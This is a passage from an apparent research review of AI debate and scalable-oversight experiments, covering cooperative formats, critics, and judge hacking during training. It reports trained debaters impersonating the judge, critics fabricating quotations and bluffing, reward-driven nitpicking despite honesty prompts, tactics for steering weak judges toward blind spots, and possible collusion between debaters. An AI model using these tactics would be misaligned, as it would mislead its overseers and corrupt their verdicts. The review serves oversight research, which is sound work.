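The experiments measured calibration with a score, *β*, which is the average squared difference between an adviser's confidence in its answer and the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A lower score is better. If an adviser is always at least 50% confident in its answer, the squared difference for each wrong answer is at least ¼, so the adviser is wrong on at most a fraction 4*β* of questions. With two such advisers, both are right on at least a fraction 1 − 8*β* of questions.

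The formal definition in the proof is different and doesn't support this conclusion. It compares an adviser's confidence in the correct answer with whether the adviser chose that answer. An adviser certain of a wrong answer would have 0% confidence in the correct one and wouldn't choose it, so it would get a perfect score.

The guarantee is weak even with the version from the experiments. Jiang and colleagues counted "high" confidence as 75%, so an adviser that was always right and always said "high" would have a *β* of 0.0625. The formula would then guarantee agreement on the right answer only half the time.

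The advisers' scores mostly reflect that they were about as confident when wrong as when right, so the judge couldn't have used their confidence to detect an agreement trap. They scored about 0.1 when they ended a turn with the right answer and about 0.5 when they ended it with the wrong one. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as good calibration in the first case and bad calibration in the second, but a model that reported "high" confidence every time would get similar scores, 0.0625 when right and 0.5625 when wrong.

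Agreement also depended on which adviser was more willing to change its answer. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its moves and Claude in 46%. This difference helps when the firmer model is usually right. But a dishonest adviser that never gave way would have a great advantage over a partner like GPT-4o, and the judge would then see two advisers in agreement. Jiang and colleagues say that debate and Disagreement Resolution are similarly vulnerable to dishonest models, but Disagreement Resolution may be more vulnerable, because in a debate the honest side is still objecting when the judge decides.

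In a test on 126 science questions, telling one adviser to flatter its partner and aim for quick agreement changed accuracy by less than one point. The experiments did not include an adviser that tries to mislead, which would be a more serious problem.

### Keeping the disagreement open

Chen and colleagues have the opposite worry about agreement, which is that it hides information the judge needs. They compare three formats according to what the debaters want:

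| Format | What each debater wants | Predicted problem |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | The judge to choose its answer | Messages may tell the judge nothing |
| Consensus-seeking | The debaters to agree | Useful disagreements disappear |
| Collaborative | To reduce uncertainty about the truth | None, if debaters really want this |

The collaborative goal is expressed as mutual information, which measures how much a message reduces uncertainty about the answer, given what people already know. A message provides one bit if it moves someone from even odds between two answers to certainty, and zero bits if the debater would have sent it whichever answer was true.

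ColMAD is a collaborative format for checking whether another model's response contains an error. Two models first check the response separately. If they agree, their verdict stands and there is no debate. If they disagree, each defends its own verdict but is also instructed to look for decisive mistakes on both sides, acknowledge its opponent's strongest correct point and name one way its own argument might fail. Software checks whether the models' quotations match the original text. A judge then reads the whole exchange and decides.

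This is almost the opposite of Disagreement Resolution, where advisers can switch sides and usually leave the judge nothing to decide. Chen and colleagues compare their format's goal to that of an inquiry dialogue, but their debaters still have sides to defend, as in a persuasion dialogue.

Three propositions about the judge's error rate support this claim. Let *R*₀ be the error rate of an ideal judge who sees only the two models' initial answers and reasoning. First, competition can't guarantee an error rate below *R*₀, because the debaters may end up in a babbling equilibrium. Second, under consensus, an ideal judge who sees only what the debaters agreed on can't do better than one who sees everything they said, and will do worse if some of the discarded disagreements would have corrected a verdict. Third, collaboration never raises the error rate above *R*₀, and lowers it if the debaters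 supply useful information.

However, Chen and colleagues compare the equilibrium that is worst for the judge under competition with the one that is best under collaboration, which favors collaboration. Suppose the judge would be wrong 20% of the time without a debate. Competition's worst equilibrium would leave that rate at 20%, while collaboration's best might lower it to 5%. Competition could also turn out well, and they acknowledge that it did in the experiments of Khan and colleagues and of Kenton and colleagues.

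The third proposition also assumes that collaborative debaters have the goal of informing the judge. Such debaters are clearly more useful than ones who may say anything to win, but giving a model that goal is difficult, and the theory doesn't address how to do it.

Extra messages can hurt a weak judge, who can't always ignore the unhelpful ones as an ideal judge can. The judges in Jiang and colleagues' study did better when the advisers had already settled most of their disagreements than when the judges heard the advisers argue them out. This wouldn't happen to an ideal judge who had the full transcript.

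### How well ColMAD finds errors

Chen and colleagues tested the formats on RealMistake, a collection of responses in which people have marked the errors. It includes 420 GPT-4 responses to three kinds of task: writing a math problem to a specification, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question has an answer. In each pairing, the judge was the same model as the first debater.

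Their main measure, F2, combines precision (the share of reported errors that are real) with recall (the share of real errors that are reported), and gives more weight to recall. A perfect score is 100:

| Debaters (the first also judges) | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | ColMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
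| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 82.2 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 81.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

ColMAD beat the other two formats in every pairing. In the four pairings that Chen and colleagues ran ten times each, it led the competitive format by 12 to 37 points and the consensus-seeking format by at most 2.6. When the two debaters were about equally good, ColMAD also beat the better model working alone by two to three points, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when one debater was much weaker.

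The results are good evidence that the competitive instructions hurt error detection, but much weaker evidence that the collaborative ones produced a good error detector. About 62% of the responses contained an error, so a program that reported an error every time would have an F2 of about 89, higher than every score in the table. F2 therefore partly measures how readily a judge reports errors, and competitive debate made judges much less ready to do so. On F1, which weights precision and recall equally, the same program would score about 77. ColMAD scored between 74 and 78, and competitive debate scored between 32 and 73.

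Competitive debate did worse partly because of a difference in procedure. ColMAD skipped the debate whenever the two models agreed at the start, while the competitive format made one of them argue for a verdict that neither had reached. Applying the same rule to competitive debate raised its scores, but they stayed below ColMAD's in every pairing. ColMAD also stayed ahead when its models debated every response.

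The other likely cause is what the competing debaters wrote. Chen and colleagues found that these debaters often misrepresented the task's requirements and tried to sway the judge with overconfident phrases such as "fundamentally flawed". An independent rater who checked claims from disputed cases found that the evidence contradicted more of them in competitive debates than in the other formats. ColMAD's advantage doesn't seem to depend on its extra safeguards, because removing the quotation checks, the confidence ratings and the requirement to name a weakness lowered its score by less than one point.

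None of the six pairings has a judge much weaker than both debaters. Chen and colleagues tested that case separately, using two copies of GPT-4o-mini as debaters and the much smaller Mistral 7B as judge. ColMAD scored about 74, compared with 53 for competition. But GPT-4o-mini scored 82 alone, so the overseer would have done better to ask it directly. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own copies, ColMAD scored about 81. The weak judge therefore accounted for most of the loss, although two copies of the same model could add little to each other's answers anyway.

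### A critic who may agree

In Elasky and colleagues' format, the critic first says whether the proposed answer is correct. The proposer and critic then give two rounds of speeches, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct.

The design followed an earlier study in which Elasky and Nakasako let both debaters come up with their own answers, and debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. When both answers were wrong, judges tended to endorse whichever arguments sounded plausible, and reading a debate made them more likely to do so. The debaters also had little reason to engage with each other, since each had its own answer to promote, whereas a critic with no rival answer can only discuss the proposal.

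The new study used 976 programming problems and the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The baseline was open consultancy. The measure, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly:

| Debater and judge | Task | Change from adding a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
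| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two changes are not. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points, because the judge got better at evaluating an unopposed proposer. On mathematics problems, which were added later, the gpt-oss pair did gain and the smaller Qwen pair again did not.

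In the three pairings that gained, the critic helped mainly by getting judges to accept fewer wrong answers. The rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points, while judges rejected correct answers about as often as before. Claude Opus 4.5 was a partial exception. It rejected too many correct answers when it saw them without any arguments, and the critic's opening statement mostly led it to accept more correct answers.

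### Why the critic must be better than the judge

A critic can be useful only if it has knowledge the judge lacks. In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when given only the answer. In the other two pairings, the critic and judge were almost equally good at this.

For a judge to gain from following a critic's advice, the critic must be better than the judge at checking answers. In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, but that isn't enough. Suppose a critic solves 60% of problems and can tell whether a solution is correct 80% of the time. If the judge can also tell 80% of the time on its own, it gains nothing by following the critic's advice.

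The judge must also use the criticism well. Elasky and colleagues examined samples of the judges' reasoning behind correct verdicts to see whether the judges had checked the answer themselves. In the successful pairings, they nearly always had. The gpt-oss judge checked the answer in 67–82% of cases without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. It summarised what the critic had said without testing it.

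Even the successful judges scored within three points of the critic. A judge that tested each criticism should sometimes have caught the critic's mistakes and scored higher than it did. In a later analysis, the researchers concluded that much of the gain came from the critic's ability and that the judges were probably just approving what it said. Similarly, the judge in Disagreement Resolution accepted nearly every consensus.

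As with Disagreement Resolution, the stronger judge gained less from the critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B judge with the 122B version of Qwen, the debate score hardly moved, from 83.3 to 83.7, because the critic was the same. The consultancy score rose from 69.2 to 80.5, so the critic's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. But the two weakest judges in the study gained nothing, so a weak judge benefits only if its critic is stronger.

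Elasky and colleagues also tried adding a second, independent adviser instead of a critic. This made no detectable difference for the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse, so a second adviser did not substitute for a critic who checked the answer.

All this fits the data, but with only five pairings it remains a hypothesis. The critic and judge in each pairing also came from the same model family. They may share blind spots, which would limit what the critic can add, or they may process each other's outputs unusually well, which would make the critic look more useful than it is.

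### Why rebuttals added little

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When the judge saw only the proposed answer and this criticism, its score was statistically indistinguishable from its score after a full debate. In the successful pairings, the two verdicts matched in 94–99% of cases.

The tasks probably explain much of this. A critic can refute a program with one input on which it fails, or a puzzle solution with one square that breaks the rule. Once the judge has seen that, another speech adds little. In theory, later rounds narrow down arguments too long to refute in one step, but these tasks didn't need that. Rebuttals might also matter more in training, because a debater that will face a reply has to prepare for it, but this study involved no training.

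An overseer who wants verdicts on tasks like these can use fewer resources by getting one answer and one independent criticism and showing both to the judge. Before relying on this procedure, the overseer should test whether the critic is better than the judge on similar problems.

### Is it still debate?

Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiments with hidden stories, objected that this doesn't sound like adversarial debate and "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". He meant that several models are helping to mark an answer and none of them is trying to win. In his view, research on scalable oversight needs to test the adversarial case; otherwise researchers are only trying out ways of arranging models.

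He also questioned the use of macro-F1, which favours judges who give both verdicts equally often. Debate could therefore look better than consultancy merely because it made the judge's verdicts more balanced. The researchers answered this objection well with plain accuracy figures. Adding a critic raised accuracy by 10.9 points for Claude, 10.8 for Gemini and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair. Accuracy for the other two pairings changed by 1.3 points or less, which could be due to chance.

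They accepted the first point, saying that their format is closer to collaborative debate and that they chose it partly to make a fair comparison with open consultancy. A grader that is ten points more accurate is useful whatever the format is called, as long as the models are trying to help. But Michael's objection applies to both Disagreement Resolution and ColMAD, since neither has been tested with a debater that has something to gain from misleading the judge. The researchers plan to train models in zero-sum and mixed-sum versions of debate. In the mixed-sum version, the proposer and critic can sometimes both lose.

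## What happens when debaters are trained to win over a weak judge?

The advisers and critics in the cooperative experiments were not rewarded for misleading the judge, and neither were the debaters in most of the adversarial ones. When the judge's verdicts are used as training rewards, a model can be rewarded for misleading the judge. Training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to a favourable verdict, even if it worked only because the judge made a mistake.

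Suppose a model tries the same hard mathematics problem eight times, and a weak judge scores each attempt from 0 to 1. One attempt is correct and scores 0.9. Six are wrong and score 0.3 each. The last is also wrong, but it scores 0.95 because it ends with "I have confirmed this result by two independent methods". A common training method compares each score with the group's average, here 0.46, and makes the model more likely to write attempts like those that scored above it. This reinforces both the correct attempt and the wrong one that claims confirmation, but it reinforces the wrong one more.

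A boast that wins over the judge on one problem will also work on the next, even if the mathematics is different. Kenton and colleagues saw signs of this in their 2026 training experiment when they used only a fifth of their problems. A model trained with an answer key did much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones. The gap was smaller when the reward came from a judge, because what earned a reward on one problem tended to earn it on the next. Random errors by the judge do less damage than consistent ones, because the model can't learn a habit that reliably exploits them.

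### Steering the argument toward a blind spot

In a debate, an opponent can object to the boast. But Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026) that debate is vulnerable when the judge errs systematically, because the debaters also decide where the argument goes and can steer it toward the judge's blind spots.

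Steering can greatly improve a dishonest debater's chance of winning. Suppose Alice is defending a false claim and can break it down in 20 ways, each of which ends with a different false statement for the judge to check. The judge catches 95% of such statements. If Alice can't tell which ones will fool the judge, she wins 5% of the time. If she can, she only needs the judge to miss one of the 20, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The judge's error rate on individual statements is 5% in both cases. Bob can truthfully say that the final statement is false, but that doesn't help him if the judge believes it.

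A judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist a debater who can choose which statements to argue for. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe the average case, because they assigned the statements their debaters argued for.

Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. If three jurors each miss 5% of false statements, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will miss only 0.7%. Alice's chance of finding a statement that fools the jury then falls from 64% to 14%. If all three have the same blind spots, it stays at 64%. This is a particular problem for juries of AI models, since the strongest AI judges in *SLMJury* (2026) shared most of their mistakes. Voting can even make things worse when each juror is more likely than not to fall for a trick, because the majority can then be even more likely to fall for it.

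A dishonest debater can gain even from a judge with no particular bias. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, gives an example in the Cognitive Revolution interview *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*. In Beth Barnes's experiments with human debaters, one winning strategy was to move the debate into an area where everything was confusing. The debaters found this strategy because they wanted to win, and the theorists had not predicted it.

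Confusing the judge makes sense for a debater who is losing. A debater with a 20% chance of winning on the merits has a 50% chance if the judge has to guess at random. The honest debater has the opposite interest, so confusion helps only the dishonest one. Training can therefore exploit a lack of ability through obfuscated arguments. Irving considers the problem unsolved and says that AI developers have done hardly any work on it.

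### Which weaknesses could debaters exploit in people?

Human judges have many predictable weaknesses. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the human sources of systematic error in a training signal. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues add in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that introducing an irrelevant third option can change which of two options people prefer, and that people often stop looking once they find something good enough.

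Liu and colleagues' detective debates show that such weaknesses can persist even when two sides argue. The average shift in verdicts was 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Each of the four tactics moved verdicts by 7 to 11 points, and extra length had the largest effect. None of these individual effects was statistically significant, so the experiment gives little idea of which tactic is the most dangerous.

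The opponents in these debates couldn't respond to the manipulation, because Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals and left the other side's speeches unchanged. With training, an opponent could learn to point out that a long speech contains only one fact, but a manipulator could also learn tactics that nobody thought to test, or adapt its tactics to a particular judge.

Exposing a tactic might help judges resist it. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But Liu and colleagues asked about manipulation only after the verdict, so some people may have called a side manipulative because they had already rejected it. Also, only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulated side.

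Judges who explained their verdicts by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on things like motive or opportunity. This too is only a correlation, but it fits the results with hidden stories, where quotations helped judges more than arguments did.

Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this difference, because there were only four stories and each kept the same order in every version. The two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first may have been easier.

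Liu and colleagues told their models which tactics to use. Training experiments, which have so far used AI judges, can test whether models discover such tactics on their own.

### Judge hacking without an opponent

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two very small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school-level word problems. There was no critic. A judge read each solution and estimated whether the answer was right, and the model's reward depended on that estimate. The table shows what happened to the smaller model under three of the judges over 150 training steps:

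| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

By the end of training, the OLMo judge accepted every answer from a model that was nearly always wrong. Even the best judge accepted more answers over training, although the model did not become more accurate. In a control run, rewarding this model with true labels produced no clear gain either, which suggests that the judge was not the only obstacle. The larger model did gain about five points from true labels, so its problem was the judge's rewards.

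Some of the wrong answers contained ordinary mistakes. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the strongest Qwen judge accepted the answer. A judge that goes by plausibility will miss a mistake like this, which a critic could point out in one line.

Wang asked whether judge hacking depends on the gap between the judge and the model it oversees, or on the quality of the judge itself. If the gap mattered most, a judge that was further ahead of its model should take longer to start accepting half of the wrong answers it would have rejected at the start of training. Wang compared a 0.5-billion-parameter model under a 3-billion judge with a 1.5-billion model under a 7-billion judge. The 3-billion judge was further ahead of its model, but it reached that point 3.5 times sooner. Across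 all 12 pairings, the models fooled better judges less often by the end of training.

Wang tested too few pairings to fully separate the two explanations. Almost all the judges were also larger than the models they oversaw, and the one smaller judge was about as good as its model at solving the problems. The results show that being more capable than the model is not enough to protect a judge, but they don't show what happens when the model is far more capable than its judge, which is the situation debate is meant for.

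### Adding a critic to the training

In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues were the first to find that debate training could make a judge more accurate. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate copies of itself about stories hidden from the judge. They rewarded each speech according to how confident the judge was expected to be in that side at the end of the debate. As the debaters got better at winning, the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Training a single adviser to persuade the same judge produced no such improvement.

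The conditions favoured debate. The debaters could show the judge verified quotations, and Arnesen and colleagues had corrected one of the judge's biases before they trained any debaters. They did this by retraining the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on verdicts by human judges. Before the retraining, it agreed with a single adviser 72% of the time, although the adviser was right only half the time.

Kenton and colleagues' experiment is a harder test because the judge and the debaters see the same problems. These resemble problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. Alice and Bob are the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model in two roles, and the judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge solves 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The larger model starts slightly below that but soon exceeds it.

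Three versions of the training differ in what determines Alice's reward:

| Alice's reward comes from | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| A judge who reads only her solution | 72.6% |
| A judge who also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The answer key | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed 45% of the gap between the ordinary judge and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they warn that this estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They ran debate training four times, the version without a critic three times, and the version with the answer key once.

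Without a critic, Alice's accuracy peaked and then fell while her reward kept rising. With Bob's critiques, her accuracy stayed near its highest level. A developer with an answer key could see the decline and stop training in time, but the tasks that debate is meant for have no answer key, so training would probably run past the peak.

Kenton and colleagues also tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. They preferred it to accuracy because a judge who approves nearly everything can still have high accuracy. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and a judge accepts 65 of those but also 20 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is 75%, but its MCC is only 0.34. In the study, the judge's MCC declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

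Without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments into her solutions that were written as if they came from the judge or Bob. Almost a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments, and later nearly all did. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Bob was there to criticise her, Alice did not learn to do this, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

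Making the judge's task easier did not work as well. When Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions to compare, Alice learned to exploit it even faster. They also had her write in short numbered steps, which lowered her peak accuracy and did not prevent hacking.

Part of debate's stability may come from slower training. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate than for the version without a critic, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Both gave her less opportunity to learn tricks in the same number of steps. Slower training alone might delay hacking, but it doesn't obviously explain why she never began impersonating the judge.

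### Keeping the critic from taking over

A critic can hack the judge too. Bob tended to win through length alone, so Kenton and colleagues limited his critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with every extra word. At 150 words he became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate, but Alice's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless the designers restrict the players.

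The 150-word limit may be too short to explain a subtle mistake in a long proof. It also works only against a bias the researchers had already noticed. They could see that Bob was winning almost every debate, and they knew that AI judges tend to favour long texts. If Bob had exploited a subtler weakness and won 55% of the time, they might have attributed the wins to good criticism.

### When the reward contradicts the instructions

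Kenton and colleagues' "Honest Broker" prompt called very clearly for cooperation. It told Bob, "Your primary duty is to the truth, not to winning at any cost," and added that misleading the judge would be a failure in his role. The rival prompt instructed Bob never to suggest that a solution was correct, even when he could find nothing wrong with it.

Bob nevertheless became the same nitpicking critic under both prompts because of how the reward was calculated. Suppose Alice's solution is right and the judge would give her all eight votes if Bob confirmed it. Confirming it would then earn Bob a reward of 0. If he instead asks whether the problem meant real or complex numbers and wins one of the eight votes, he earns 0.125. Most quibbles also earn 0, but they never earn less than an honest confirmation, and training strengthens the ones that work.

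Training also overrode harmful instructions. In another test, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, sometimes clumsily, and once she wrote that she was supposed to give a wrong answer. Later in training she ignored the instruction and solved the problems, because being right was the easier way to win. Her peak accuracy was about the same as that of an Alice with the normal prompt.

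Training did not make Bob more honest, though. When Kenton and colleagues told him to mislead a deliberately weakened judge, he was vague at first and often missed Alice's obvious errors. Later he invented arithmetic errors, and training did not correct this. Whenever Alice was right, his instructions and his reward both favoured attacking her. A Bob with normal instructions also learned to bluff in front of this judge, so the reward alone may have been enough to cause the bluffing. In all these runs, the reward shaped the players' final behaviour more than their prompts did.

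Training debaters to win could undermine formats that rely on prompts for cooperation. ColMAD asks each debater to acknowledge the other's strongest point and name a weakness in its own case. If training rewarded debaters whenever the judge chose their verdict, each admission would reduce their chance of reward, and they would probably learn to make empty ones. A critic that is allowed to agree with the proposer would have the same incentive as Bob if its reward rose whenever the judge rejected an answer.

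Disagreement Resolution would probably fail differently. Its advisers agree on nearly every question, and the judge almost always accepts what they agree on. If both advisers were rewarded when the judge accepted an answer, they could earn the reward by agreeing quickly, whether or not they were right. They would still look cooperative, so a developer might not notice the change.

Nobody has trained debaters in these three formats this way, and mathematics with a zero-sum reward is only one case. Developers can still use cooperative prompts with models that follow them, but keeping a format cooperative during training requires a reward that favours cooperation.

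Even a reward for honesty might not be enough. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever way it went, but he improved slowly. This reward would be impossible on tasks without a key, but it shows what Bob could learn under ideal conditions. A separate test showed that he had learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, so ignorance was not the main obstacle. The judge may have been too inconsistent for him to learn from, or too hard to persuade.

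### When does another turn help?

Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added almost nothing to a critic's first statement, but their debaters had not trained against the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a third turn, in which Alice answered Bob's critique, helped a weaker judge but not the ordinary one.

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem alone. Without a critic, Alice hacked this judge very quickly. Bob's critique slowed the decline in her accuracy, and Alice's rebuttal slowed it further. With all three turns, she was nearly as accurate as she had been with two turns under the ordinary judge.

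In the debates, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution and claimed that she had misread the question. Alice replied in bold type and capitals, accusing him of misconduct. The judge still went back to examining the mathematics, perhaps because once Alice denied writing a quotation, the judge could easily check it against her solution. A rebuttal would offer less protection against a bluff that the judge couldn't check.

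Arcadia Alignment, a research group, compared debates of different lengths without training any models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and up to 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated the probability that the solution's author deserved to win. The process cost around $500 per question.

The researchers used these scores to imitate the effect of training. In best-of-*n* selection, a player draws *n* texts at random and keeps the one that scores best for its side. If the 50 solutions are ranked from worst to best by the judge's score, the chance of keeping the one at rank *r* is

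(*r*/50)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/50)ⁿ.

Each solution has a 2% chance of being chosen with one draw, but the judge's favourite has an 18% chance with ten. Researchers can therefore increase the pressure to please the judge by drawing more solutions, then check whether the chosen ones are more often correct. They can apply the same pressure to the critic by favouring critiques that lead the judge to give the solution the lowest score.

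On programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge preferred raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On ARC-AGI-1, an earlier and easier set of the coloured-grid puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic, and debate raised it more.

Proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, were an exception. A critic reduced judge hacking there too, but a rebuttal lowered accuracy, and letting the model think longer worked better than debate. On the other two kinds of task, longer thinking did worse than debate. The main analysis used only 28 questions, so these differences between tasks are suggestive at best.

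### Does the critic need training too?

The argument for zero-sum debate assumes that each side improves because the other does. Arcadia Alignment found no clear sign of this. Having a critic helped, but making it better at winning, by choosing its strongest critiques over its ordinary ones, did not make the final solutions detectably more accurate.

Kenton and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that Bob, the critic, has to train alongside Alice. In their preliminary runs, using critics that did not learn during training gave results that were the same as or worse than using no critic.

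The difference may come from how much each method can change Alice. Best-of-*n* selection only chooses among solutions that a model would already write, while training can gradually teach her a new trick, such as impersonating the judge, and spread it to every question. Over many training steps, Alice might learn what a fixed critic overlooks. A fixed critic could therefore be good enough for choosing among a few dozen solutions but not for a full training run.

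Noise is another possible explanation. Arcadia Alignment's estimates depend on fewer critiques as selection becomes stricter, so the method could miss a small benefit from a better critic. Its debaters also had to write without hidden reasoning, so a critic would sometimes list several false flaws before finding the real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust it. Neither experiment settles the question, but the training runs are closer to what a developer would do.

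### How answers can improve while the critic misleads the judge

Another training experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss alongside their own, produced a critic that clearly hacked the judge. Both debaters were a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The task was again mathematics. The proposer's accuracy rose during training. With the weak judge, it rose more than it did with a single adviser but less than it did with an answer key.

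Meanwhile, the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version of the debate, where it spoke last, it learned to say first that the solution looked correct, then reverse itself in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. A stronger judge, the same Qwen model as the debaters, eventually did so too, but it took longer.

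It seems strange that a proposer could learn mathematics from a judge who rejects good work. The explanation is that the proposer learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Let *a* be the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer and *b* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Being right raises the proposer's chance of winning by *a* − *b*. If a fraction *p* of its answers are correct, the judge's accuracy is

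*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*).

These two quantities can move in opposite directions. Suppose 90% of the answers are already correct, and the critic learns to attack everything:

| | Mild critic | Harsh critic |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts correct answers (*a*) | 90% | 50% |
| Judge accepts wrong answers (*b*) | 60% | 10% |
| Proposer's gain from being right (*a* − *b*) | 30 points | 40 points |
| Judge's accuracy | 85% | 54% |

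With the mild critic, the proposer gains 90 − 60 = 30 percentage points by being right. With the harsh critic it gains 40, even though the judge is far less accurate. The harsh critic hurts correct answers a lot but wrong ones even more, and the proposer still does best by being right.

The example also shows why the two training experiments may disagree less than they seem to. The researchers in the Qwen experiment measured the judge's accuracy, which falls by 31 points in the example. Kenton and colleagues measured MCC, which would fall only from 0.27 to 0.24. They also used harder problems and a word limit, so the difference in measures probably explains only part of the disagreement.

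A developer who only needs the trained model's answers could accept a misleading critic. In that case nobody reads the debates after training, and a critic that bluffs equally against every answer mostly adds noise, which slows learning. But if people also rely on the verdicts, for instance to decide whether to trust a particular answer, a judge that rejects half of the correct answers is close to useless.

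The bluffs also have to hurt wrong answers at least as much as right ones, for each kind of answer and not just on average. Suppose the judge accepts a correct proof by an unfamiliar method 20% of the time, because it is easy to ridicule, and a wrong proof in a familiar style 30% of the time. Training would then push the proposer toward the wrong proof. This problem is more limited in mathematics, where a final answer is either right or wrong, than in research plans, where the best idea may well be the hardest to defend to a weak judge.

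Both teams used an answer key to tell that the answers were improving. Without one, a developer would see only that the critic often wins and the judge rejects a lot of answers, which would also happen if a very good critic faced a bad proposer. The developer could test the model on similar problems with known answers, but would have to assume that the results carry over to problems without known answers.

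The critic and the proposer are usually the same model. Kenton and colleagues trained one set of weights for both roles, so the model that learned to solve problems correctly under the weakened judge also learned to make up quotations. They cite earlier evidence that reward hacking can lead to broader misaligned behaviour, but they did not test whether Bob's bluffing affected the model outside debates. Training the critic as a separate model would let a developer discard it afterwards, but it would take twice the memory.

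## Can debaters be rewarded for cooperating without colluding?

A developer who wants debaters to keep cooperating during training has to reward cooperation, because training reinforces whatever is rewarded, even when it contradicts the instructions. But two debaters with a common interest may collude, which here means that both gain by leaving the judge misinformed. Collusion doesn't require a secret agreement or even an intention to deceive.

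### Three ways to pay for cooperation

Suppose a museum curator asks two AI systems, Alice and Bob, whether a painting is genuine. It is a forgery, but the evidence is in the paint's chemistry, which she doesn't understand. She would approve a joint report 90% of the time if it said the painting was genuine and 60% of the time if it said the painting was forged. If Alice and Bob disagreed, she would approve their report 30% of the time.

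The simplest cooperative reward pays each of them one point if she approves the report. On average they earn:

| Report | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "forgery" | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| They disagree | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Both say "genuine" | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The debaters earn most by misleading the judge. Bob has no reason to expose the error, because doing so would cut his reward from 0.9 to 0.3.

A developer could pay for agreement instead, whatever the curator thinks:

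| | Bob says "forgery" | Bob says "genuine" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice says "forgery" | 1 each | 0 each |
| Alice says "genuine" | 0 each | 1 each |

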